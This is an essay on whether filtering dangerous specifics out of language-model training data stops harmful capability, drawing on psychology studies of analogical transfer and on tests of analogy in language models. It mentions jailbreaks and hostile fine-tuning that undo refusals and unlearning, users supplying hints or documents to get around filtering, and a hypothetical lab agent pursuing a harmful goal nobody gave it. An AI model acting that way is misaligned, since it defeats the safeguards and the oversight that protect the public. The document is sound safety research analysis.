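# Whether abstract reasoning learned from harmless data transfers to dangerous concrete tasks

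## The proposal to teach general reasoning without dangerous details

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of existing text. The collection covers most of what people write about, so the model learns about hazardous subjects as well as useful ones. One proposal for making such models safer is to remove the dangerous details (the recipe, the quantities, the order of the steps) from the training text and keep the general patterns of reasoning that make a model helpful with thousands of ordinary tasks. If this works, the model will reason well but be unable to help anyone build a weapon.

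The worry is that a model that learns a general pattern from harmless material may be able to apply it to something dangerous, and may find the missing details elsewhere. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how far people carry what they learn from one subject to another. Machine-learning researchers now face much the same problem with language models.

### How a language model learns

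Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the prediction error, or loss. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades each attempt, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training. Improvements increasingly come from this later stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article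 on an international scientific assessment, so a model can also acquire a dangerous ability after pretraining. Researchers measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. For example, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured medical knowledge with questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

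### A schema and its specifics

A harmless example illustrates the terms. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. The general divides the army, sends each group down a different road and has them all arrive at once. The medical puzzle has the same solution, since several weak rays aimed from different directions add up to a destructive dose only where they meet.

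| General pattern | Fortress story | Tumour problem |
|---|---|---|
| A target lies in the middle of something worth preserving | Fortress at the centre of a country | Tumour inside a patient's body |
| Full force along one path does damage | Mines destroy the army and nearby villages | Strong rays destroy healthy tissue |
| Weak force along one path is not enough | One small group cannot take the fortress | One weak ray leaves the tumour intact |
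| Weak forces converge from several sides | Small groups arrive together by different roads | Weak rays meet at the tumour |

The left-hand column is a schema, which is a general pattern of problem and solution without the details of any one case. The specifics are the facts, names, quantities and procedures that turn a schema into a solution to a concrete case. The fortress story is the source case, from which a person learns the schema, and the tumour problem is the target case, to which the schema might apply.

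Someone who has learned a schema still has much to work out when applying it. Gick and Holyoak point out that their two cases do not match perfectly. The puzzle never mentions that there are several paths to the tumour, so the solver has to supply them. Rays also do not divide the way an army does, so the solver may have to imagine several machines. A working doctor would need to know much more, starting with the dose that healthy tissue can survive, but the experiments did not ask for this. *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) used the same puzzle and accepted any answer in which rays reached the tumour from several directions at the same time, even if it did not mention that the rays were weak. That is a fair test of whether people carry over an idea, but it does not show whether they could treat a patient. Similarly, knowing the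 outline of a dangerous task is not enough to be able to do it.

Transfer occurs when learning from one case improves performance on another. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, distinguish near transfer, as when a mechanic repairs a new car whose engine resembles older ones, from far transfer, as when a chess player applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics. They add that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions with no strict measure. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of transfer studies, sorts them along nine dimensions and rejects the search for a single figure for the strength of far transfer. So the question of whether a model's reasoning transfers to dangerous tasks probably has no single answer, and will depend on which tasks are considered and how they differ from the material the model learned from.

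People also often fail to see that an earlier story is relevant, but use it successfully once someone tells them it is. Catrambone and Holyoak explain that spontaneous transfer requires a person to notice the analogy and then apply it, while hinted transfer requires only applying it. Someone who wants to misuse a model can supply the hint if they know which pattern to point to, so a model that would never make the connection unprompted offers little protection against that person.

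Harmful competence is the ability to complete a dangerous task, as distinct from the willingness to attempt it. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still be fully able to do so.

### Why remove the details and keep the reasoning

Many existing safeguards target a model's willingness to help with dangerous requests. Developers train the model to refuse after pretraining has already given it the knowledge, and Rathi and Radford note that this training can be bypassed by jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the refusal, or by further fine-tuning by someone who wants the harmful answers. Machine unlearning, additional training intended to erase knowledge from a finished model, targets competence directly but has not held up much better. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that hostile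 fine-tuning has consistently undone state-of-the-art methods within dozens of training steps. The most resistant methods last several hundred steps when outside teams attack them. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can neither monitor how people use the copies nor recall them.

The main attraction of working on the training data is that knowledge a model never acquired should be harder to bring out. But Casper and colleagues note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are uncertain whether an attacker would have trouble getting the data for it. If so, much of the protection comes from the scarcity of dangerous documents outside the model.

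The other motive is that general reasoning is too useful to give up. A developer could make a model harmless by making it incapable, but nobody would use it. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, notes that the same facts about virology can help someone design a vaccine or a new pathogen. This applies even more to skills such as planning an experiment or finding the fault in a procedure, which are useful in almost every technical task. Developers who want to keep a model useful therefore have to target the dangerous details.

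Some researchers want a similar separation for reasons unrelated to safety. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that pretraining does two unrelated things, filling a model with knowledge and making it intelligent. Karpathy thinks the knowledge is probably holding models back because they rely on it too much, and he would like to remove some of it and keep a "cognitive core". *General intelligence requires reward-based pretraining*, a 2025 position paper, also proposes separating knowledge from reasoning, after experiments in which models' reasoning transferred poorly to obscure programming languages.

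It is not clear that anyone can do this. The software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that people learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples and generalise only after much practice, so a model stripped of the examples might lose the techniques too. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), which describes a model that keeps rare facts in a separate memory bank, acknowledges that there are few results on whether knowledge and reasoning can be separated. But Goedecke's objection seems stronger against Karpathy's plan than against the safety proposal. Safety requires removing only the dangerous examples, and a model could learn about converging forces from examples about fortresses without reading any dangerous ones. The objection would apply where a useful technique has no harmless examples, or too few.

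### Three ways to take specifics out

The simplest method is to delete whole documents. A classifier, usually a smaller model that sorts texts into categories, scores each document for hazardous content, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold. This can discard a long, useful article because of one paragraph, and it can miss a revealing sentence in an otherwise harmless page. A model can learn from many such sentences together. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019, learned some basic French, apparently from short French phrases scattered through the English text.

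Developers can instead delete passages or single tokens. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. They compared two methods, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a blank marker replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the sentences coherent, but the model may still form some idea of the subject from the context. Removal avoids that risk but leaves gaps in the text. Both methods keep the surrounding words, which is why deleting tokens did less damage to neighbouring subjects such as biology than deleting documents did. Some developers already redact text on a large scale, though for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical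 Report* (2026) describes scrubbing personal information and sexual content from the model's pretraining data, and mentions filters tailored to individual harms only as future work.

A developer can also rewrite the material in abstract form. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used software to find the names of people, places, organisations and other entities, and replaced each with a placeholder that gives its type and a number. Each entity keeps the same number throughout a document, so a reader can follow what it does without learning its identity. Models trained on the rewritten text recalled almost no facts on their own, but they did as well as ordinary models, or better, when given the relevant passage.

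Cohen and colleagues wanted models that rely on evidence instead of memory, so their method would need changes to serve a safety purpose. They left numbers and dates in place so that the text would still make sense. In a dangerous procedure, the quantities and temperatures may be the specifics that matter, and a method that keeps them could remove the wrong details. The software also missed more than a tenth of the names, and a description such as "the 44th President" can still identify someone whose name has been removed.

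Rewriting text for safety does not always make it more abstract. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns unsafe text into passages that explain the risks, but it aims to preserve the essential facts. Training on these passages may change how willing a model is to help with something dangerous, but it affects the model's competence much less.

### Two supports for the proposal

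For a model to have harmful competence at some task, its general reasoning has to reach that task and the specifics have to come from somewhere. The safety argument therefore has two supports, and either is enough on its own:

- (A) The schema that the model learned from harmless source cases will not carry over to the dangerous target case.
- (B) The schema will carry over, but the task also needs specifics that the model lacks and cannot get.

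The proposal fails only if a person meets two conditions: they can apply the general reasoning to the dangerous task, and they have or can find the missing details. In the tumour example, someone who has read the fortress story but never thinks of using converging rays, even after a hint, fails the first condition. Someone who thinks of it at once but doesn't know what dose healthy tissue survives, and can't find out, fails the second. A person with both the idea and the dose still has to operate the machine, and some dangerous tasks may depend more on that kind of practical skill than on any fact.

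Relying on (A) is awkward because developers want to keep general reasoning for its ability to transfer to tasks that were never in the training data. They would have to hope that it transfers to useful tasks but not to dangerous ones, although both may use the same schema. That could happen if dangerous tasks are unusually different from any harmless task, but developers would need to show this case by case. (B) appears safer to build on.

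The hardest part of (B) to satisfy is "cannot get". A model that was never trained on a fact may find it through a web search, or a user may paste it into the prompt. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to be ignorant of biological threats still answered questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. The two supports can also weaken together. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field on the web, and Casper and colleagues think the same may hold for language models, though they know of no direct test in large ones. If so, a model with the right schema can more easily find the specifics it lacks.

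Evidence on (A) comes from studies that teach one kind of case and test another. Some teach people a rule in the abstract and then give them a concrete problem, some compare how people and models reason about different subjects, and some train models on artificial data that contains no facts about the world. If abstract training improves performance on concrete tasks, that weakens (A) but does not affect (B). Evidence on (B) comes from models whose developers filtered a subject out of the training data, and from attempts to have models infer a missing fact from scattered clues. If a filtered model fails a closed-book test, in which it must answer from what it has learned, it might lack the facts or be unable to reason about them. An open-book test, which supplies the needed passage, helps to distinguish these explanations.

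Researchers who work on the problem treat it as open. Casper and colleagues list 16 technical challenges, one of which is to find out whether, in practice, a model can become dangerous by learning only from harmless documents that a filter has let through. BlueDot gives the example of a model that never saw instructions for making a bioweapon but might put them together from scientific papers that look harmless individually. Casper and colleagues take the possibility seriously because earlier experiments had shown models inferring general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. They want to know how much innocuous data, and of what quality, a model would need to learn something dangerous, and how the answer changes as models grow. They think small, simple settings could help answer these questions, but that the most useful evidence would come from realistic changes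 to the training data of frontier models.

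## Knowing a pattern and noticing that it applies

Support (A) holds only if what a model learns from harmless tasks does not transfer to dangerous ones. Psychologists have measured transfer in people since 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the old doctrine that school subjects such as Latin strengthen the mind in general. They had people practise a narrow judgement, such as estimating the areas of small rectangles, and then tested them on larger areas and other shapes. The practice helped much less on the new shapes than on the old ones. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that learning transfers only to the extent that two tasks share identical elements. If they were right, keeping dangerous particulars out of the training data would do much to limit a model's ability to perform dangerous tasks, because harmless and dangerous tasks would often have little in common.

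Charles Judd answered in 1908 with an experiment in which boys threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target is not quite where it appears to be. Judd explained this to only one of two groups. With the target twelve inches down, both groups did equally well, so the explanation was no substitute for practice. When Judd moved the target to four inches, the boys who knew the principle adjusted quickly, while the others kept missing. A general principle can therefore help with a case the learner has never practised. But the boys were still throwing the same darts into the same water, so they hardly needed to notice that the explanation was relevant. Someone who had read about refraction a year earlier might not have thought of it.

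### Where transfer breaks down

*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) divides solving a problem by analogy into four steps, which may overlap in practice. In the fortress example, a person first has to store the story in a usable form, including why the general could not send the whole army down one road. When they meet the tumour problem, they have to recall the story (retrieval). They then have to match the parts of the two problems (mapping), so that the army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour. Finally, they have to adapt the solution, for instance by using several ray machines where the general divided one army.

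An experimenter can find out which step failed by letting people try the problem, giving them a hint and letting them try again. Someone who succeeds only after the hint must have stored the story and been able to map and adapt it. Pedone et al. (2001) explain that this person failed at first because they didn't retrieve the story.

Gick and Holyoak found that only 8% of 50 students who had read no story thought of using converging rays to solve the tumour problem. Among 47 students who had the fortress story in front of them and knew it might help, 76% did. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised a story about wine merchants, the fortress story and a story about identical twins, in that order, for what they were told was a test of recall. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem, and 11 of the 12 solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint,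 three did, though two of them gave only part of the solution and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

Gick and Holyoak tested whether people do better after a hint simply because they have had more time. Ten students read an irrelevant story between attempts at the problem. One had solved it before reading the story, and the other nine never did.

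Holyoak and Koh report that, across this line of experiments, typically about 10% of people find the solution with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and 75% with both. On those figures, nearly two thirds of the people who fail with the story alone succeed after the hint, so most failures are failures of retrieval. A quarter of people still fail after the hint, so the other steps also cause some failures, though fewer.

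People seem to grasp a general pattern poorly from a single story. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to draw the pattern, or schema, out of one story by having people summarise it, by adding a sentence that stated the principle, and by adding a diagram. None of this helped much. A second story with the same solution did help. In it, a fire chief has a ring of neighbours throw their buckets of water on a blaze at the same moment. People who described how the two stories were alike often worked out the schema as they did so, and those who described it well were more likely to solve the tumour problem. The sentence and the diagram also became useful once people had two stories.

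Catrambone and Holyoak then separated the effect of reading two stories from the effect of comparing them, and tested how long the benefit lasted.

| Before the tumour problem, participants had | Solved without a hint | Solved in the end | Experiment by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read no story | 8% | no hint given | Gick and Holyoak |
| Memorised the fortress story among two unrelated ones | 20% | 92% (a separate group, with the hint from the start) | Gick and Holyoak |
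| Read and recalled the fortress story alone | 41% | 76% | Gick and Holyoak |
| Read two matching stories | 16% | 74% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Read two matching stories and compared them | 47% | 68% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Compared two matching stories, then spent half an hour on a questionnaire | 11% | 71% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Compared two matching stories a week earlier | 7% | 47% | Catrambone and Holyoak |

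Comparing the stories tripled the number of people who found the solution unaided but made no real difference to how many found it in the end, so the benefit was in noticing that the stories applied. After half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, people solved the problem unaided only about as often as those who had never read a story, even though most could still use the stories when told to. Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got unaided transfer after a week's delay, but only by using three stories, asking detailed questions about the features that mattered, and rewording the tumour problem to bring out what it shared with the stories.

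Adaptation can fail too. In one version of the fortress story, the general finds a single unguarded road. The matching medical solution is to send the rays down the oesophagus, an open passage to the stomach. One student matched the parts correctly and concluded that the doctor needed "one approach" that would reach the tumour without touching healthy tissue, but could not see how a body could contain such a route. This student had the schema but lacked the fact needed to complete it. Novick and Holyoak (1991) studied the same step with mathematical word problems, and told some students which parts of the old problem corresponded to which parts of the new one. Many still failed because they could not adjust the old procedure to fit. Real technical tasks are probably more like these word problems than like the tumour puzzle, which people can solve with a single idea.

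### Surface likeness and shared relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory explains what makes two cases analogous by describing each at three levels. Objects have attributes, as when a fortress is large and made of stone. First-order relations connect objects, as when an army attacks a fortress. Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when the mines *prevent* the army from attacking in full force. An analogy pairs each object in one case with one object in the other so that the relations carry over, whether or not the paired objects are alike. People prefer to carry over relations that form a connected system, usually a causal one, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. The relations must also be arranged in the same way. If A causes B and B causes C, a case where x causes y and y causes z matches, but a case where x causes y and z causes y does not,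 although both contain two causal relations.

*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) tested whether the similarities that make an analogy good are also the ones that bring it to mind. Thirty students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots a featherless arrow at a hawk and misses. The hawk offers him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. About a week later, the students read 18 new stories and wrote down any old story that each one reminded them of. Some of the new stories shared the plot but not the characters, such as one about a country that makes peace with an attacker by selling it computers. Others shared the characters but not the plot. In one of these, an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers in return for a promise of safety, and he later shoots her with an arrow that carries them. Both kinds kept individual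 events similar to those in the old stories.

The stories with similar characters reminded students of the original 78% of the time, and the stories with the same plot only 44% of the time. But when the same students rated how well conclusions from one story would apply to the other, they gave stories with the same plot 4.40 on a five-point scale and stories with similar characters 2.80. The rating instructions had included a warning against superficial resemblance, which may have pushed the students towards plot, but the ratings still depended on shared relations when Gentner and colleagues removed the warning in a follow-up. They explain the results with a two-stage model in which a quick memory search first picks out many roughly similar cases, and a slower process then checks the structure of those cases. The first stage may miss a good analogy with an unfamiliar surface.

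Holyoak and Koh varied surface and structural similarity separately in the convergence problem. Their source story was about repairing the filament inside an expensive, sealed light bulb. In some versions the repairer used lasers, which resemble X-rays, and in others ultrasound, which resembles them less. This was a surface change, because the solution works the same way with either. They also changed why the repairer needed several beams. In some versions a strong beam would break the glass, just as strong rays would destroy healthy tissue. In others, no single machine was strong enough. This was a structural change, because if the machines are just too weak, the beams don't have to come from different directions to protect the glass.

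| Light-bulb story | Solved the tumour problem without a hint | Solved it in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | 51% | 68% |
| Ultrasound | 26% | 64% |
| Strong beam would break the glass | 54% | 78% |
| No machine strong enough | 23% | 54% |

Without a hint, each change roughly halved the success rate. With the hint, the surface change hardly mattered, but the structural change still mattered. Each version had only about 16 readers, and Holyoak and Koh caution that several surface changes at once might also make mapping harder.

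The proposal to remove dangerous details would delete the names, substances and places that belong to a dangerous subject. These are mostly surface features, and the relations in harmless texts would remain. If the result for people also holds for models, the deletion would make a model less likely to connect a harmless pattern with a dangerous task, but would do little to stop it applying the pattern once someone had pointed to it. A developer who relies on (A) should therefore compare the constraints that shape the solutions to harmless and dangerous tasks. A dangerous task about an unfamiliar substance may have the same constraints as an ordinary manufacturing problem, and then the unfamiliarity offers little protection.

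### When people do notice

People transfer what they know unaided more often than the fortress experiments alone would suggest. Holyoak and Koh also gave the light-bulb problem to students whose psychology textbook had discussed the tumour problem. Three to seven days after the class discussion, without anyone mentioning the connection, 81% of them found the converging solution, against 10% of students from sections that used other textbooks. The light-bulb problem involves lasers and the tumour problem involves X-rays, which are similar enough for one to bring the other to mind. Christensen and Schunn (2005) also found unaided transfer when people left a puzzle unsolved and later came across a clue while doing something else. Gick and Holyoak had found no benefit from a similar order with the tumour problem, so the effect seems to depend on the problem.

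Comparison helps well beyond these puzzles. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught negotiation strategies to novices and found that those who compared two cases used the strategy better in a new negotiation than those who studied the same cases separately. A meta-analysis of 57 experiments by Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013) found that comparing cases improved learning by about half a standard deviation on average over other methods, including studying the cases one at a time. The advantage was larger when learners looked for similarities, when teachers stated the principle after the comparison, and when the test came immediately. The last condition fits the steep drop that Catrambone and Holyoak saw after half an hour. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found that comparison can even help people recall cases they stored long before, because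 comparing two examples gives them a more abstract pattern to search their memory with.

A language model trains on far more examples of most common patterns than the two or three stories used in these experiments. Training might therefore have some of the same effect on a model that comparing stories has on people, although it never explicitly requires the model to identify what two documents have in common. The human studies cannot show whether training has this effect.

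Experts notice that a pattern applies more often than novices do because they see problems differently. When Chi, Feltovich and Glaser had people sort physics problems in 1981, novices grouped them by the objects involved, such as pulleys or inclined planes, while experts grouped them by the physical law needed to solve them. But Gentner and colleagues describe an experiment by Laura Novick in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often first recalled a problem that only looked similar, though the experts discarded it more quickly.

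Novick and Holyoak also found that mathematical expertise predicted how well people transferred a solution, while general skill at analogies did not. This is the strongest support for the safety proposal in this literature. If the same is true of models, removing a dangerous subject would take away the facts and also make a model worse at telling which general patterns fit the subject and how to adapt them. However, expertise in neighbouring subjects, which developers want to keep, might help almost as much.

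### How far is far?

Whether any of these results should count as far transfer depends on what one measures. *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, by Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, describes transfer along nine dimensions. Six concern the context: the subject matter, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose of the activity, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken. The other three concern what is transferred: how specific or general the learned skill is; whether the test measures speed, accuracy or a change of approach; and how much the person has to remember unprompted.

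The fortress story and the tumour problem differ greatly in subject matter but are very close by most other measures, because participants read the story and solved the problem on paper, in the same room and within the hour. Catrambone and Holyoak kept the subject matter fixed and increased the gap in time and setting, and unaided transfer almost disappeared. So we can learn little about the effect of subject matter alone from a study that finds no transfer after a week and in a different room.

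Several of these dimensions mean little for a language model, which does not forget its training because time has passed and has no physical location that could change between training and use. Subject matter and the demand on memory still matter. Barnett and Ceci distinguish tasks in which a person only has to carry out a known procedure from tasks in which the person must also recognise that it applies, or must recall it with no cue. A user who pastes a worked example into the prompt and asks the model to follow it has turned the hardest kind of task into the easiest.

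### Who supplies the hint

Whether transfer happens spontaneously or needs a hint matters differently for misuse and for unprompted behaviour. The argument below is inferred from the human experiments, none of which involved dangerous tasks or machines.

A person who asks a model for help with a dangerous task has already named the target case, but that may not be enough. Gick and Holyoak's participants also had the tumour problem in front of them, and did not think of the fortress story until they were told that one of the stories might help. They still had to work out which one and how. A user can easily give a model a hint this vague, or ask it to list problems from other fields with the same constraints and then try each in turn. Once one person has found a prompt that works, others can copy it.

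The main weakness of this argument is that the participants had at most three stories to choose from, while a model has to choose from everything in its training data. "Something you know may be useful" is a much weaker hint when there are millions of candidates, so the 75% figure may overstate how much a user with no technical background would get from a model. Still, 75% is a better guide to the risk than 30%, because a determined user will keep trying and can learn from each failed answer what to ask next.

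A model acting without such a request has to make the connection itself. If an AI agent managing a laboratory's supplies were pursuing a harmful goal that nobody gave it, it would have to recognise that a technique from its ordinary work would serve that goal. Evidence that models seldom make such connections would be somewhat reassuring about this agent, but we could infer little from it about deliberate misuse. Even for the agent, the reassurance would be only partial, because if one attempt in twenty produces the connection, an agent that runs thousands of times will find it.

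### Do language models show the same gap?

The best-known early evidence on analogy in language models is *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, which Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu published in 2023. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 several kinds of analogy test, including number patterns modelled on a standard intelligence test and puzzles in which a change to one string of letters has to be repeated on another. GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of them. When given the tumour problem, it proposed the converging solution only after it was shown the fortress story. This result is hard to interpret because the problem is famous and its solution was very likely in GPT-3's training data.

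Critics replied that the letter puzzles were too familiar. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and later Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, used puzzles with scrambled alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell found that people coped well and that GPT models did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered that the scrambled puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models were bad at, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it could write and run code. These models are now old, and the results are little evidence of what current ones can do. The tests also measured mapping far more than retrieval, because almost every prompt contained both the source and the target, so the model didn't have to find the right source among everything it had learned.

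There is less evidence on retrieval, and it suggests that models may fail differently from people. *Schema for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz in which GPT-4 retrieved many plausible analogies for a problem but often chose a wrong one because it was superficially similar. The typical person in the fortress experiments thinks of no analogy at all. If models tend to produce too many analogies, a user who can tell good ones from bad could pick the right one, and how rarely people transfer spontaneously would be a poor guide to what the model will come up with.

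Chen and colleagues looked directly for what they call "schema dormancy", in which a model fails to use a relevant pattern of reasoning on its own but can use it when the prompt calls for it. This is close to the difference between spontaneous and hinted transfer. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions in science, statistics and finance, each with one solved example. In the comparison condition, the example came with its reasoning written out. In the other condition, a series of prompts asked the model to describe the new problem in general terms, draw a schema from the example, revise the schema to fit the problem and then answer.

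Adding the written-out reasoning to the example changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in each subject. Adding the schema steps raised accuracy from 46.1% to 51.0% in science, from 44.7% to 51.1% in statistics and from 36.0% to 40.3% in finance. The average gain was 5.1 points. Five of the seven models benefited, and smaller models gained the most. So the models could use an example better than they did by default, but the improvement was much smaller than the rise from 20% to 92% in the fortress experiment.

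This may not be the same gap as in people. Some of the gain may come from the extra work the schema steps make the model do before it answers. More importantly, the gain was largest, at 6.5 points, when the example was essentially the same problem as the question, and it shrank as the two grew less alike. With a biology example and questions in chemistry or physics, the method did worse still. People, by contrast, benefit most from a hint when the source looks nothing like the target. Near transfer, where the schema helped most, is the least worrying kind for someone relying on (A).

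Chen and colleagues also repeated a classic test of human comprehension, in which a vague passage about sorting things into piles makes sense only to readers who know that it describes doing laundry. When they added the words "Washing Machine", the small model Llama-3.1-8B concentrated its attention (the weights that determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token) on fewer words. They take this as a physical trace of schema activation. This is weak evidence, because almost any relevant word would probably change those weights, and the measurement does not show that the model understood the passage better.

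All of these experiments put the source case in the prompt. A closer test of (A) would put it only in the training data, then compare how often a model solves the target case with and without a pointer to the source case. A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues came somewhat closer to this. Two models wrote their own examples before answering, and they did better when they also wrote out a schema. A user can ask for examples and a schema in a single prompt without knowing which example would help.

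## Whether people taught in the abstract can solve concrete problems

In the fortress experiments, people read a story and had to work out the general pattern. A developer who removes dangerous details from training text would leave a model with something closer to the pattern itself. The nearest human equivalent is a lesson that teaches a rule with few or no concrete details, followed by a concrete problem. Psychologists have run many such lessons, mostly in mathematics and statistics.

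### From algebra to physics and back

Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, chose two school topics that share their mathematics, although teachers and textbooks rarely mention the connection. An arithmetic progression is a sequence of numbers that grows by the same amount at each step. An object under constant acceleration gains the same amount of speed every second, so its speeds form an arithmetic progression, and so do the distances it covers in successive seconds. The sum of a progression is the number of terms multiplied by the average of the first and last terms:

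sum = n × (first + last) / 2

In one algebra problem, a mechanic cuts nine metal rods whose lengths rise evenly from 6 to 10 feet, which takes 9 × (6 + 10) / 2 = 72 feet of metal. In the matching physics problem, a jet takes off after eight seconds, covering 25 metres in the first second and 375 in the last, so its take-off run is 8 × (25 + 375) / 2 = 1,600 metres long.

Twelve able ninth-graders studied either an algebra topic or a physics topic until they could solve all the test problems. The next day they tried three problems from the other topic. The experimenters presented these as a pretest for a new chapter and didn't mention any connection between the topics. The six students who had learned algebra used their new equations on 72% of the physics problems. The six who had learned physics used theirs on 10% of the algebra problems, and only one of them did so at all. The groups were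 tiny, but Bassok and Holyoak had seen the same pattern in an earlier classroom study, with rates of 72% and zero.

The students thought aloud as they worked. Those who knew the algebra treated acceleration as another constant difference, put the numbers into the equation and gave no sign that the problems were unfamiliar. The one physics student who made the connection did so hesitantly, by analogy. In a problem about the growing diameter of a tree, she said the starting size was "like the beginning speed" and decided to try the formula to see if it worked. By the next problem she was talking about "the first amount", so she may have begun to form the general version that the algebra students had learned directly.

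Bassok and Holyoak attribute the difference to what students learn about when a procedure applies. After years of word problems, algebra students know that the story hardly matters. Physics students learn to check for a moving body, a straight line and a constant acceleration before they use the equations. A second experiment, in which 22 college students took the algebra lesson with examples only about money, only about people or only about motion, supports this explanation. The students whose examples were all about motion later used the equations on 85% of problems about money or people. So the physics students were held back by having learned that their equations were for motion, rather than by the motion examples themselves.

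The physics students got 94% of the algebra problems right, the same score the algebra students got in physics, so the 10% is not a failure rate. They added the terms one at a time or used algebra they already knew, and they took nearly twice as long on the problems that asked for a sum. A capable person can solve a problem even when a schema fails to transfer. Someone who wants to rely on (A) therefore has to show that the model cannot do the dangerous task, which is harder than showing that it does not use a particular method.

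### Symbols and measuring cups

In 2008 Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler went further and argued in the journal *Science* that concrete examples get in the way of transfer. They taught undergraduates a small mathematical system, the group of order three. It has three elements and an operation that combines any two of them into one of the three. Neither the order nor the grouping affects the result. One element, the identity, leaves whatever it combines with unchanged, and every element has a partner with which it makes the identity. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 behave this way if one adds them and keeps only the remainder after dividing by three:

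| Combine | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The students never saw these numbers. In the symbol version, they played archaeologists working out how an ancient civilisation combined a flag, a square and a circle. In the cup version, they played workers at a detergent company. They combined measuring cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or full, and said how much was left over. For example, two cups that are each two-thirds full fill one container and leave a third. Everyone learned the rules, practised them and took a test.

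Students then did the transfer task, a children's game from another country. *“Concreteness fading” promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge* (McNeil and Fyfe, 2012), which reused the materials, describes the game, in which children point to a series of objects, such as a vase and a ladybird, and a child must point to the correct final object to win. The experimenters did not teach the rules. They showed students some examples and told them that the rules were like those of the system they had just learned.

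The two groups did about equally well on the lesson itself, with 80% for symbols and 76% for cups, but on the game the symbol group scored 76% and the cup group 44%. According to Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008), students who had learned from two or three concrete examples were also just guessing, and explaining to them how two of the examples were alike did not help. When 20 students compared two examples for themselves, about 44% of them did well on the game and the others still guessed. Students who learned from the cups and then the symbols also did worse than those who learned from the symbols alone.

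These students had the kind of hint that helped most people in the fortress experiments, but the cup group still failed. Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler (2009), in *Concrete Instantiations of Mathematics*, stress that the group failed despite the prompt and the lack of delay. If they were right, developers could take some comfort that a model would not apply what it learned from concrete harmless cases to other cases, even when a user pointed out the connection. Abstract training data would be riskier by comparison.

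Later experiments largely undermine that reassurance. Jones (2009), in *Transfer, Abstraction, and Context*, objected that the symbols and the cups differed mathematically as well as in concreteness. De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics*, repeated the experiment in Belgium with an extra test. They argued that the children's game is itself abstract, since combining a vase with a ladybird means no more than combining a flag with a square. They therefore tested some students on slices of pizza instead, using a story in which a cook burns part of every order.

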